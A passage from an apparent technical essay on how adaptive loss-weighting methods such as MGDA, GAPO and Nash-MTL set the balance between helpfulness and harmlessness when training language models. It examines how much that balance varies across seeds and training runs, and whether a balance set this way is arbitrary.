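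In most runs, the weights barely moved, so the methods behaved much like fixed weighting. For MGDA, equally strong noise in both gradients could explain this, since such noise pulls the weights towards one half, but exact gradients of equal length would have the same effect. Recomputing the weights on larger batches could show which explanation is right, but Xin and colleagues used a single batch size for all the translation models.

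Adaptive methods can settle on steady weights that still perform poorly. When the second language was Romanian, which had about 600,000 training examples compared with 41 million for French, a fixed mixture of about 30:70 gave the best test results on both languages. The adaptive methods settled near equal weights and did significantly worse on test data. On the training data, their results again lay on the fixed-weight front, so the models differed in how well they generalised.

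### Seeds and learning rates

Xin and colleagues also compared the variation between seeds with the variation from tuning the learning rate. Researchers often try just three learning rates, each ten times the last, and report the best result. Xin and colleagues simulated nine such searches by multiplying all three rates by each whole number from 1 to 9. The standard deviation of the nine best results was 6 to 7 times that from rerunning the best learning rate with different seeds. If the two sources of variation are independent, seeds account for only 2 to 3% of the combined variance (own calculation).

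These figures describe only performance, but under minibatch MGDA the learning rate can also change the balance between tasks, because it determines how far noise pushes the model along the front before training stops. In the earlier example with two quadratic losses, N1 = 3 and N2 = 1, a model that starts at s = 0.6 ends at −0.49, on the harmless side of the midpoint, after 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01. With a learning rate of 0.001, it ends at 0.17, on the helpful side (own calculation). Runs that differed only in their seed would reveal neither shift.

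Results vary even more when different teams repeat the same method. Xin and colleagues collected published error rates on CelebA, the face-photograph dataset, and found that five earlier papers reported errors from 8.25% to 10.82% for MGDA. In one of these papers MGDA beat fixed weighting by 1.4 percentage points, and in another it lost by 2.1. Xin and colleagues suspect that the baselines were poorly tuned and that some papers reported results on validation data, which can make a model look better than it is because researchers also use that data to decide when to stop training.

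### How precise do the weights need to be?

In *Reasonable Effectiveness of Random Weighting*, Lin, Ye and colleagues (2021) tested whether adaptive methods work because they find the right weight at each step, in which case random weights should do badly. They compared twelve adaptive methods with random weights redrawn at every step. In the main version, they drew one number per task from a normal distribution and converted the numbers into positive weights that sum to 1.

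On NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes with three tasks, random loss weights scored 1.04% better than equal fixed weights, averaged over the tasks. Only two of the twelve adaptive methods improved more, the best by 1.36%. In a test of recognising paraphrases in four languages, random loss weights had the highest average accuracy, 90.25%, compared with 90.00% for equal weights and 89.49% for MGDA-UB. The margins are small and the main results have no error bars. But Lin and colleagues also repeated the NYUv2 experiment eight times for each of five weight distributions, and every distribution outperformed equal weights, including one that put all the weight on a single random task at each step.

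Random errors around a fixed weight largely average out, and Lin and colleagues note that random weighting is a noisy version of training with the average weights. With two goals, the weight in their main version would vary from step to step with a standard deviation of 0.26. In the quadratic example, where the front runs from −1 to 1, a learning rate of 0.01 would then give the final position s a standard deviation of only 0.04. Tossing a coin at each step to decide which goal gets all the weight would raise this to 0.07 (own calculation).

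The weight at any one step therefore doesn't have to be very precise. The average weight may still matter, because all five distributions averaged to equal weights and so the experiment didn't test it. The separate task scores on NYUv2 suggest that shifting the average does matter. MGDA-UB scored only 0.38% better than equal weights overall, but it was worse at labelling the parts of a scene, with a score of 50.4 against 53.8, and better at judging the direction of surfaces, with a mean error of 22.8 degrees against 23.6. Random loss weights stayed close to equal weights on both tasks, at 54.1 and 23.4 degrees.

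Lin and colleagues argue that random weights beat equal ones because the extra noise helps training escape narrow minima, which tend to generalise poorly. Kurin and colleagues (2022) give a related explanation for adaptive methods in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*. As Xin and colleagues summarise it, these methods regularise the model by accident, and equal fixed weights can match them on popular benchmarks if developers regularise carefully. Regularisation here means any measure that limits overfitting, not the penalty on uneven weights discussed earlier.

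Xin and colleagues disagree in part, since their adaptive methods mostly reached different balances from equal weighting. On the Cityscapes street scenes, where one loss was about ten times the other, most of the best fixed-weight models gave the larger loss a weight below 0.2. Both explanations could hold for different datasets. A developer who replaced an adaptive method with well-regularised fixed weighting would keep the same balance if the method only reduces overfitting, but would change which goal the model favours if the method moves the model along the front.

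### One trained model per method

None of these experiments involved helpfulness and harmlessness, but the GAPO paper tests that trade-off directly. The scores given earlier are for prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset Li and colleagues trained on. They also scored the models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which they did not train on. The table gives the HH-RLHF scores and the share of responses counted as harmless on each dataset.

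| Training | Helpfulness, HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, HH-RLHF | Harmless responses, PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless responses, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5.75 | 5.25 | 69.2% | 75.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.44 | −5.02 | 38.9% | 51.3% |
| Harmlessness only | −2.53 | 13.07 | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Safe RLHF | 7.62 | 5.70 | 68.4% | 75.8% |
| Fast RL | 12.37 | 8.54 | 79.8% | 86.8% |
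| MGDA | 10.90 | 8.22 | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| GAPO, exponent 1 | 12.56 | 9.82 | 83.8% | 89.5% |
| GAPO, exponent 2 | 12.87 | 9.58 | 82.2% | 88.9% |

Fast RL, another adaptive method, starts with equal weights on the two rewards and updates them during training. It dominates MGDA on HH-RLHF, but neither dominates the other on PKU-SafeRLHF. The model trained only for helpfulness is the most helpful on PKU-SafeRLHF, but on HH-RLHF it is less helpful than four of the models trained for both goals. How a model compares with the others therefore depends on the test prompts as well as its training.

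The paper gives one score per method, with no seed count or error bars. This matters most for small differences, such as the one between the two versions of GAPO. On both datasets, exponent 2 gives slightly more helpfulness and less harmlessness than exponent 1. But both results come from the same two trained models, so they don't show that another pair would differ in the same way. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the share of harmless responses is 1.6 percentage points lower with exponent 2. With about 8,200 test prompts, prompt sampling alone would give that difference a standard deviation of about 0.6 points (own calculation). The two models therefore probably do differ, but the cause could be the exponent or random variation between training runs.

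Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the models, and exponent 1 did much better than exponent 2. This test used 129 prompts for helpfulness and 83 for harmlessness. With 83 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points, not counting variation in training (own calculation).

One of Li and colleagues' sample prompts, which asks for a subtle remark making fun of someone's appearance, is closer to the borderline requests where a shift in balance should show most. The helpfulness-only model wrote an insult, the MGDA model declined to mock but then gave a double-edged compliment about the person's clothes, and GAPO with exponent 1 refused and suggested sincere compliments instead. The example can't be used to compare the exponents, because the paper prints the same long response, word for word, for exponent 2 and for the model before preference training. This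 is probably a copying error, since the responses were sampled with some randomness. Even without the error, one response from one model would be little evidence of how often that model refuses, let alone how often a retrained one would.

The main comparison doesn't include a model trained with equal fixed weights. Fixed weighting appears only in a separate test against P-GAPO, the version of GAPO that accepts a user's weights, at helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. P-GAPO did better in most cases at 0.4 and 0.6, and fixed weighting did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. The results therefore can't show whether GAPO's balance is more or less repeatable than that of equal fixed weights.

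### What the error bars measure

Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested for statistical significance in their experiments with MGDA-Decoupled. They trained two small models, Gemma with 2.6 billion parameters and Qwen with 0.5 billion, on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, but not harmlessness. GPT-4o compared each model's responses with the best-rated response in the dataset, and the model's score was its percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses.

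On Gemma, MGDA-Decoupled raised this score by 2.3 points over the starting model, the only significant gain among five methods. Equal fixed weights raised it by about 1 point. The significance test was a paired bootstrap, which redraws the test prompts many times and checks how often the gain persists. Because the trained models stay the same, the test doesn't measure how much the result would change if training were repeated.

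The test also compared each method with the starting model rather than with fixed weighting. The next-best method's gain of 1.5 points over the starting model was not significant, so MGDA-Decoupled's lead of about 1.2 points over equal weights probably would not have been either. Variation between training runs would add to the uncertainty. The paper reports no repeated training, but if we assume that retraining with a new seed changes each score with a standard deviation of 1 point, a given one of two equally good methods would lead by at least 1.2 points about one time in five (own calculation).

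MGDA-Decoupled beat equal weights on all four goals with both models, by 0.3 to 1.4 points. Vári-Kakas and colleagues take this as evidence that it ends closer to the Pareto front. But these eight wins come from only two pairs of trained models, and one lucky run could lead on all four goals at once.

A similar doubt applies to a claim about balance. On Qwen, MGDA-Decoupled did better on instruction following, and MGDA on unit gradients did better on the other three goals. Vári-Kakas and colleagues conclude that the two methods move towards different points on the front and that these trade-offs are inherent to the algorithms. But the differences are about 1 point or less, and one would need to know that they recur when each method is retrained before attributing them to the algorithms.

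They also expect methods like theirs to help more where goals conflict more, such as with helpfulness and harmlessness. Their four datasets shared prompts and responses, and their strong penalty for moving away from the starting model pulled all four gradients in the same direction. If conflict increases the benefit, it could also increase the variation between runs, because the same weight error changes behaviour more when the goals conflict.

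A study by He and Maghsudi comes closer to comparing the spread of results under adaptive and fixed weighting. They trained GPT-2 (125 million parameters) on film reviews, with one reward for sentiment and another for length. Their plot compares two adaptive methods, PAMA and MGDA-UB, with a fixed weighted sum, and shading shows the standard deviation over eight trials. PAMA scored higher on both rewards, and MGDA-UB had no advantage over fixed weighting.

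Eight trials give only a rough estimate of spread. If the results follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be between 0.66 and 2.0 times the measured one. One method's measured spread would have to be more than 2.2 times another's for the difference to be significant at the 5% level (own calculation). Eight trials could therefore reveal a method whose results vary wildly, but would miss many differences that matter to a developer.

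Separate error bars for each reward also don't show how much the difference between the rewards varies across runs, which matters most for the balance. Suppose each reward has a standard deviation of 1 between runs. If the two rewards always rise and fall together by the same amount, some runs are better than others, but the difference between the rewards never changes. If one always rises by the same amount as the other falls, the difference has a standard deviation of 2, and all the variation is in the balance (own calculation). The error bars are identical in both cases, so a paper would have to report the correlation between the two rewards across runs, or the spread of their difference, to distinguish them.

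None of the GAPO experiments, the MGDA-Decoupled experiments or this comparison on film reviews shows how much the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness varies when adaptive training is repeated, or whether it varies more than under fixed weighting. SAW's tests on tool use and summarisation don't involve that trade-off. The earlier predictions about noise, including that repeated runs could agree closely on a balance nobody chose, therefore remain untested for these two goals.

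Testing a method on several models is a different kind of repetition. Chen and colleagues report that RACO consistently reached better trade-offs than existing alternatives on summarisation and safety tasks, with models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Agreement across families makes it less likely that a lucky seed explains RACO's lead. It doesn't show how much results vary when the same recipe is repeated, because the starting models differed and Chen and colleagues adjusted the strength of the correction to the model.

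### Repeating a method from its description

A second team also needs to know exactly how the first one trained its model. The main text of the MGDA-Decoupled paper gives a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, but the table of settings in its appendix gives 1 × 10⁻⁷. A fivefold difference could change both the model's performance and its balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

A sign discrepancy in the GAPO paper could affect the balance more directly. Its appendix adds the KL term to the helpfulness reward with one sign and to the harmlessness reward with the opposite sign. In the helpfulness reward, the term is the usual penalty, but in the harmlessness reward it rewards the model for moving away from its starting point. With equal weights on the two goals, the terms would cancel and leave no penalty. With more weight on harmlessness, training would push the model away from its starting point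 (own calculation). This is probably a misprint, but a team that followed the printed formula could get a different balance from the published one, regardless of the seed.

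## How much does aligned behaviour vary when the same recipe is run again?

Repeating ordinary post-training, without adaptive weights, doesn't produce exactly the same behaviour either. In the largest available study, changing only the order of the post-training examples changed a model's overall refusal rate by roughly two percentage points, and a new pretraining run changed it more. Adaptive weighting makes the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness less reproducible only if it adds to this variation.

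### Repeating training from the start

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 models to find out which stage of training determines the requests a model refuses. They started from DataDecide, a public collection of base models, which have only learned to predict text. For each of 25 data recipes (a source of text plus rules for filtering it), they took three one-billion-parameter models from separate pretraining runs. They then gave every base model the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals, and the same DPO training. They did this twice per base model, with seeds that changed only the order of the examples.

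Each model responded 20 times to each of 3,212 harmful requests. Its profile is the list of its non-refusal rates, one per request. The table compares the profiles of pairs of models, after a correction for the noise from having only 20 responses per request. The last column takes the requests that one model does not refuse at least 90% of the time and gives the share that the other model also does not refuse at least that often.

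| Pair of models | Correlation of profiles | Shared among requests usually answered |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model, different post-training seed | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Same data, different pretraining run | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Different data | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Which requests a model refuses therefore depends mostly on its pretraining run. Reusing the pretraining seed does not reproduce the same pattern of refusals. Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more from its original seed, with identical initial parameters and data order. After post-training, the refusal patterns of models from these separate runs correlated at 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds than to the 0.985 for models that share a base model. In a shorter test, the parameters of such runs already differed after one step, probably because graphics processors add numbers in a varying order, which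 changes the rounding. A developer who wants to keep a behaviour has to keep the trained base model as well as the seed.

The data recipe accounts for 49% of the variance in the overall non-refusal rate across models, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares are uncertain, with a 95% interval of 11% to 37% for the post-training seed. A single model's rate typically lies 3.44 points from the average for its data recipe, so comparing two recipes using one model from each gave the wrong order in 23.4% of comparisons. If the variance behind this 3.44-point spread splits between pretraining run and post-training seed in the same 32:19 ratio, the seed alone contributes a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (own calculation).

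The size of these differences depends on the automated judge, which missed many refusals. The average non-refusal rate was 53% by the judge's labels, but a check against human labels lowered this to 28%.

### How the profile can stay the same while the rate moves

Even with a correlation of 0.984, the post-training seed can affect the overall refusal rate. The correlation measures whether the requests one model refuses more often are also the ones the other refuses more often, so a shift that affects all requests alike doesn't change it.

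Suppose a model's non-refusal rates for different requests are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and a second run raises the log-odds of answering each request by 0.2. A rate of 50% becomes 55%, while a rate of 99% becomes 99.2%. The overall rate rises by 3.3 points, yet the two runs' rates correlate at 0.999 across requests (own calculation).

Two runs could have nearly identical profiles but different balances between helpfulness and harmlessness. In the earlier example of a risky request with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 in the helpfulness weight changes the log-odds of answering by 0.2.

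The overall rate is better evidence, but it could change for two reasons. The model may have become more willing to answer in general, including harmless requests that sound dangerous, in which case the balance has shifted towards helpfulness. Or it may have become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which makes it less harmless without making it more helpful. Chang and colleagues' main results cover only requests that a model should refuse, so they don't show which explanation is right.

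### Randomness in answering and in training

A chatbot usually picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same trained model can refuse a request and then answer it when asked again. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely word.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) isolated the effect of sampling responses by leaving the models' parameters unchanged. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful prompts, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of prompts. Even at temperature zero, it changed for 5% to 12%, partly because of hardware rounding and partly because the judge sometimes gave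 identical responses different labels. Labels were least stable for requests about copyrighted material, where it is unclear whether complying does harm. For 89% of these requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed.

Randomness in answering matters a great deal for one request but mostly averages out over many. If a fifth of Larsen's prompts were equally likely to be answered either way and the answers to the rest never changed, the overall rate would have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Chang and colleagues collected about 64,000 responses per model, so answering noise contributes at most 0.2 points to their overall rates (own calculation). Adding prompts does not reduce the variation from training in the same way, because one training run can shift the answers to many prompts together.

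The harmfulness scores of 0.73 and 0.82 mentioned at the start reflect both sources of variation. Fraser and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on two datasets of everyday instructions, using five seeds per setting. The score is the share of 440 unsafe instructions that a model carried out. The widest range came from a one-billion-parameter Llama model after four passes over one dataset, with responses sampled at temperature 0.7.

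A range of 9 points among five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 3.9. With one response per instruction, random variation in the responses could contribute a standard deviation of at most 2.0, which leaves about 3.3 for training (own calculation, subtracting variances). This is the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues found, so the usual figure is lower. The fine-tuning data also contained no safety examples, so nothing in training kept the refusal rate stable. The experiment therefore measures how unevenly a model loses its earlier safety training, which could vary more than the balance reached when training targets both helpfulness and harmlessness. Fine-tuning made the model more harmful on average in every setting, though the amount varied.

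Error bars computed only from the test set miss the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) varied only the training seed, evaluated at temperature zero, and found that this variation was about twice as large as the sampling error that papers usually quote.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in the same runs

Researchers have to score helpfulness and harmlessness on the same trained models to see whether the balance between them moves. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) does this for supervised fine-tuning with five seeds. The training data mixes harmful requests paired with refusals, ordinary requests, and harmless requests that sound harmful. The paper also lowers the weight on the harmful examples in separate runs, so the effect of changing the seed can be compared directly with that of changing a fixed weight.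 The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, in percent.

| Weight on harmful examples | Harmless requests answered, OR-Bench-Hard | Harmless requests answered, OKTest | Safe responses, JailbreakBench | Safe responses, four other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (five seeds, ± standard deviation) | 66.0 ± 0.7 | 92.6 ± 0.9 | 96.2 ± 0.5 | 97.9 ± 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 67.6 | 96.0 | 91 | 93.6 |
| 0.5 | 68.6 | 96.7 | 86 | 87.8 |

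Halving the weight lowers safety by about 10 points, more than 20 times the standard deviation between seeds. The paper does not repeat the runs with lower weights, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be seed noise. A large systematic bias in the weights would therefore probably affect the balance here more than the choice of seed.

The scatter may be too low to serve as a general baseline. The paper lists data order among the things its five runs shared. If that means every seed used the same order, the runs omitted one of the main sources of variation in fine-tuning.

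*Safety for Whom?* (2026) found larger differences between just two seeds. It trained the model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political persuasion while still answering factual questions about politics. Across three training recipes and up to twelve passes through the data, the seeds differed by at most 8.0 points in refusals of harmless requests and 2.3 points in unsafe answers. These are the largest of 35 differences on each measure, so a typical difference is smaller. At the end of training, the seeds differed in refusals of harmless requests by 3.2 points for one recipe and 0.4 points for the other two (own calculation from the reported standard deviations).

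Neither paper reports how the helpfulness and harmlessness scores vary together across seeds, so the published spread doesn't show how much the balance between them varies. The error bars on film-review rewards have the same limitation.

### DPO and reinforcement learning

Most adaptive methods for language models use DPO losses or rewards, so seed studies of DPO and reward-based training are a closer comparison than those of supervised fine-tuning. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026), DPO on general preference data made models refuse fewer harmful requests. The drop hardly varied with the seed, averaging 32.2 points with a standard deviation of 0.8 over three seeds.

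The loss depended much more on the data used at the end of pretraining, which developers seldom check. Lu and colleagues trained a second group of models that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, where they replaced general web text with text about safety. After supervised fine-tuning, the two groups were within about a point of each other on refusals, capability and instruction following. After the same DPO training, the second group lost only 24.0 points, with a standard deviation of 0.1, which was 8.2 points less than the first group lost. A developer who repeated the DPO stage on either group would get consistent results and wouldn't see the effect of the pretraining data.

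Liu and colleagues compared several post-training methods using the same seeds. They trained models on political survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, and varied the share of Democratic answers in the data from 0% to 100%. That share works much like a fixed weight between two conflicting goals. They then measured how often the model's answers matched the Democratic majority, as a percentage of the answers that matched either party. The table gives the standard deviation of this percentage over three seeds, in percentage points, combined across all the mixtures. GRPO is group relative policy optimisation, the reinforcement-learning method described earlier.

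| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Then DPO | Then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.3 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.3 | 1.2 | 6.4 |

DPO gave the steadiest results on all three models. GRPO was the least steady on two of them, possibly because it also samples its training responses at random. If opinions are any guide, the baselines could differ in steadiness by a factor of five, so researchers should compare each adaptive method, whether DPO or reinforcement learning, with its own fixed-weight version.

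These figures can also be expressed as errors in a weight. With Llama-3.1-8B and supervised fine-tuning, raising the Democratic share of the data from 40% to 60% raised the outcome from 26% to 72%, or 2.3 points for each percentage point of Democratic data. A seed standard deviation of 4.2 points is therefore equivalent to a weight error of about 0.018. For DPO the equivalent error is about 0.009 (own calculation). If helpfulness and harmlessness behaved similarly, lasting differences of 0.01 in the average weight between adaptive runs would be hard to distinguish from seed noise, but a bias of 0.25 would be obvious in a comparison with a fixed-weight control.

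Capability studies give a rough idea of how much other reinforcement-learning runs vary. *SD-Search* (2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search tool and measured a standard deviation of 0.8 points over five seeds, against 0.7 for a competing method based on supervised fine-tuning. In *PRIOR* (2026), where models use tools to answer questions about images, three GRPO runs had a standard deviation of 0.19 points from one starting model and 1.08 from another. If the true standard deviations were equal, three runs from each model would still give a ratio this large, in either direction, about 6% of the time (own calculation, assuming normally distributed results).

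A standard deviation can also hide what happens in individual runs. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) repeatedly trained RoBERTa-large, a text classifier, changing only the seed. Most runs scored about 0.97, but roughly one in five failed, several of them scoring close to chance. Almost no run scored near the average. At this failure rate, five runs would include no failures about a third of the time, and three runs would include none about half the time (own calculation). None of the safety studies above reports such a split, but those with two or three seeds per setting could easily have missed one.

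### Reward models and underspecification

A developer who repeats the whole RLHF recipe also retrains the reward models. *Helping or Herding?* tested the effect of this with 25 reward models per task and size, each combining one of five pretraining seeds with one of five fine-tuning seeds. On new comparisons from the same helpfulness dataset, the three-billion-parameter models were right 69.2% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. Yet they often differed on which response was best. In the paper's summarisation experiments, training a language model against one of the reward models increased these differences, especially when the KL penalty was weak. As with refusals, changing the pretraining seed mattered more than changing the fine-tuning seed.

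D'Amour and colleagues described this problem in 2022 as underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it produces models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently on other data. Testing on held-out data therefore can't reveal the difference. As a language model trains, it learns to produce responses unlike those the annotators compared, so the reward model has to score responses unlike those it was tested on.

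Underspecification also limits what fixed weighting can achieve. Choosing λ in advance fixes how much each loss counts, which removes the freedom to move along the Pareto front. But many sets of parameters can still reach nearly the same weighted loss, and the resulting models may respond differently to a borderline request if the training data contains little like it.

With two reward models, a difference in scale is enough to change the balance, even if each model still ranks responses the same way. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* trained its ten reward models as small scoring layers on top of one frozen language model. The gap between their scores for the preferred and rejected responses varied substantially, so the models differed by more than a constant offset. Suppose a retrained harmlessness model gives refusals of the risky request a reward of 1.2 instead of 1. With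 equal fixed weights and β = 0.1, the probability of answering falls from 50% to 27% (own calculation). Rescaling each reward model's scores to a standard spread would remove much of this effect, but not disagreements about which response is better.

### Why adaptive weighting can't take the blame

None of these repeated runs used a training method that recomputes the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. The variation came from data order, initial values, sampled responses, rounding and earlier stages of training, all of which also affect adaptive methods. If ten MGDA runs differed in their refusal rates, part of that spread would also have appeared under fixed weighting.

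Suppose fixed weighting gives a standard deviation of 2.1 points and an adaptive method gives 3.0. If the sources of variation are independent, adaptive weighting contributes a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (own calculation). If a paper reported only the adaptive runs, readers could wrongly attribute all 3.0 points to the method. Even if both methods had the same spread, the adaptive method could still have a systematic bias, which repeated runs do not reveal.

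The right baseline also depends on which training stages the developer repeats. Two weighting methods usually start from the same base model, so variation between pretraining runs doesn't affect the comparison. The remaining variation comes from the post-training seed and, if the developer retrains them, the reward models.

When the starting models do differ, the contrast between the methods may be weaker than the quadratic example suggests. In that example, the final result depends on the starting point under exact MGDA but not under fixed weighting. Yet Chang and colleagues and Lu and colleagues used fixed recipes, and their models' final refusal rates still differed depending on pretraining. Real fine-tuning may stop too early to remove the starting model's influence, and DPO is designed to keep the model close to its starting point. If an adaptive method's final balance varied with the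 starting model, researchers could attribute this to the weighting only if fixed-weight runs from the same starting models varied less.

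## Is a balance set by gradient geometry arbitrary in a sense that matters?

An adaptive method's balance is arbitrary in a sense that matters unless someone has compared it with the alternatives and can give reasons for it. Fairness arguments and bargaining axioms are reasons to prefer some adaptive rules to others, but the balance still depends on things like the units of the losses, the list of goals or the starting model. Fixed weights are just as arbitrary if a developer accepts them by default.

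### The charge

The case against adaptive weighting rests on four premises:

1. Many balances are efficient, so efficiency doesn't pick one.
2. Choosing among efficient balances is a value judgement.
3. Under adaptive weighting, the balance depends on loss scale, sampling noise and the starting model.
4. These quantities carry no information about how much helpfulness and harmlessness matter.

If all four hold, something unrelated to anyone's values has settled a question of value. Chen and colleagues raise a narrower objection in the RACO paper, that MGDA may ignore the user's trade-off. This objection fails if the user specified no trade-off and the rule is a good way to set the balance.

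Supporters of adaptive methods can accept much of this. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues propose an adaptive method in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (2022), but agree that there is no clear way to choose between Pareto-optimal solutions without assumptions about the user's preferences.

The fourth premise is the least secure. A starting model may already have a balance that people considered during earlier safety training. Noise could also be informative, since annotators who disagree produce noisier gradients, and disagreement might be a reason to give a goal less weight. But noise energy also depends on batch size. Doubling the harmlessness batch would shift the balance without changing anyone's opinion, so the rule doesn't separate any moral information in the noise from the rest of it.

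### Fairness to the worst-served goal

Vári-Kakas and colleagues defend adaptive weighting on grounds of fairness. Fixed weights can favor goals that are easier or close to what the base model already does, which they call "procedural unfairness". MGDA instead improves the worst-served goal as much as possible at each step. They illustrate this with a cluster of similar goals, such as helpfulness and coherence, whose gradients oppose a single harmlessness gradient.

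If a developer splits helpfulness into four goals with identical gradients, the harmlessness gradient is at 120 degrees to them, and all five gradients have length 1, then a step of unit length with equal fixed weights lowers each helpfulness loss by 0.97 and raises the harmlessness loss by 0.28 (own calculation). The same step with MGDA lowers all five losses by 0.50, just as it would with a single helpfulness goal. Under MGDA, harmlessness therefore doesn't get worse merely because the developer listed more helpfulness goals.

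Improving the worst-served goal is only one idea of fairness, though. Ban and Ji (2024), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Multi-Task Learning*, borrow a family of rules from communication networks, where engineers divide capacity among users. Each rule maximises the sum over goals of

x^(1−κ) / (1−κ),

where x is the rate at which a step lowers that goal's loss. With κ = 0, this corresponds to equal fixed weights. As κ approaches 1, it gives Nash-MTL, the method of Navon and colleagues, and as κ grows without limit, it gives MGDA. A developer who picks MGDA for its convergence proofs has also picked an extreme position on how much priority the worst-served goal deserves.

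Benchmarks can't settle which position is right. When Ban and Ji trained networks to recognise 40 attributes in face photographs, MGDA's average performance loss was 14.9%, compared with 4.2% for equal fixed weights and 0.4% for their own method. But averaging over attributes lets a large gain on one make up for a loss on another, and a supporter of MGDA's rule denies that it does.

### What the bargaining axioms justify

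Nash-MTL treats each goal as a player in a negotiation over the next step. A player's utility is the rate at which the step lowers its loss, and if the players fail to agree, the model stays where it is. The mathematician John Nash proved that exactly one solution satisfies four axioms:

- **Pareto optimality:** no other agreement is better for one player and at least as good for the rest.
- **Symmetry:** the order of the players makes no difference.
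- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** removing options that the players didn't choose leaves the agreement unchanged.
- **Invariance:** multiplying a player's utility by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves the agreement unchanged.

The solution maximises the product of the utilities. With two goals, it has a simple form. Let c1 and c2 be the weights on the gradients. They satisfy

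c1²‖g1‖² + c1c2(g1·g2) = 1 and c2²‖g2‖² + c1c2(g1·g2) = 1.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives c1‖g1‖ = c2‖g2‖. Nash-MTL therefore follows the sum of the two unit gradients, the same direction as GAPO with exponent 1 (own calculation).

Navon and colleagues call invariance the only axiom that is not natural for multi-task learning, but defend it because without it one large gradient can dominate. Invariance seems easy to accept for helpfulness and harmlessness, since their scores have no meaningful unit. Symmetry is more contentious because it gives the two goals equal standing, and that value judgement is what is in dispute. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) uses a generalised solution in which each player has a preference weight, and the symmetric solution is the special case of equal weights.

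Symmetry also makes the balance depend on the number of players. In the example with four helpfulness goals, Nash-MTL lowers each helpfulness loss by 0.72 and the harmlessness loss by 0.25, because four identical players act like one player with a weight of 0.8 (own calculation).

The axioms also apply to each step, not to the final balance. Bargaining at each step starts from the current model, however lopsided it is, and ends once the model reaches the Pareto front, where no step can improve both objectives. Nash's theorem can therefore justify how a step divides an improvement between the objectives, but not the final balance.

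### Multiplying one loss by ten

A change of units should not change how a model treats a risky request. For the earlier example with two quadratic losses, the table shows the effect of multiplying the helpfulness loss by 10 on the final position s, which runs from −1 (all harmlessness) to 1 (all helpfulness) (own calculation). Training starts at a distance of 1 from the midpoint of the front, equally far from both optima, and uses exact gradients and small plain steps.

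| Method | Original losses | Helpfulness loss × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights | 0 | 0.82 |
| MGDA | 0 | −0.36 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 0 | 0.52 |
| GAPO, exponent 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GAPO, exponent 2 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Nash-MTL | 0 | 0 |

As with the earlier factor of 4, fixed weighting moves towards helpfulness and MGDA towards harmlessness. In Ban and Ji's family, multiplying a loss by 10 multiplies its term by 10^(1−κ), which is 10 for κ = 0 and one tenth for κ = 2. The step stays the same only at κ = 1, where the term becomes a logarithm and the factor becomes an added constant (own calculation).

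Multiplying one loss by ten doesn't change MGDA-Decoupled's weights, but it makes that loss's gradient ten times as long before the weights are applied. If the two gradients are nonzero and point in opposite directions, the method can stop only where the losses are equal in their current units (own calculation). The end point therefore depends less on the starting model than it does under MGDA, but more on the assumption that equal losses mean equal success.

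Murthy, Gupta and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter test in *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning*. They replace a loss with any increasing function of it, such as the fourth power of a positive loss, which ranks all models in the same order. The one-step version of their method, DiBS-MTL, passes because it adds unit gradients, which this replacement doesn't change.

Murthy and colleagues point out that Nash's solution is guaranteed to stay the same only when losses are rescaled or shifted by a constant. That is true of bargaining over whole losses, but Nash-MTL bargains over one small step at a time. For a small step, applying a smooth increasing function to a loss only multiplies its gradient by a positive number, so an exact Nash-MTL step should not change (own calculation). Murthy and colleagues nevertheless count Nash-MTL among the methods that were not robust in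 their experiments. One possible reason is that practical versions solve for the weights approximately and may reuse them for several steps.

GAPO with exponent 1 passes both the rescaling test and the earlier test of splitting a goal into four, so units and duplicate goals don't affect its balance. But the balance still depends on the starting model, because GAPO leaves a model wherever it first reaches the Pareto front.

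### Equal progress in what?

MGDA reduces the losses equally, while Li and colleagues prefer proportional reductions. Either approach is fair to people only if a lower loss corresponds to something those people value. Vári-Kakas and colleagues reply that all their goals use the same DPO formula, so a higher loss is a calibrated sign that a goal is further from convergence.

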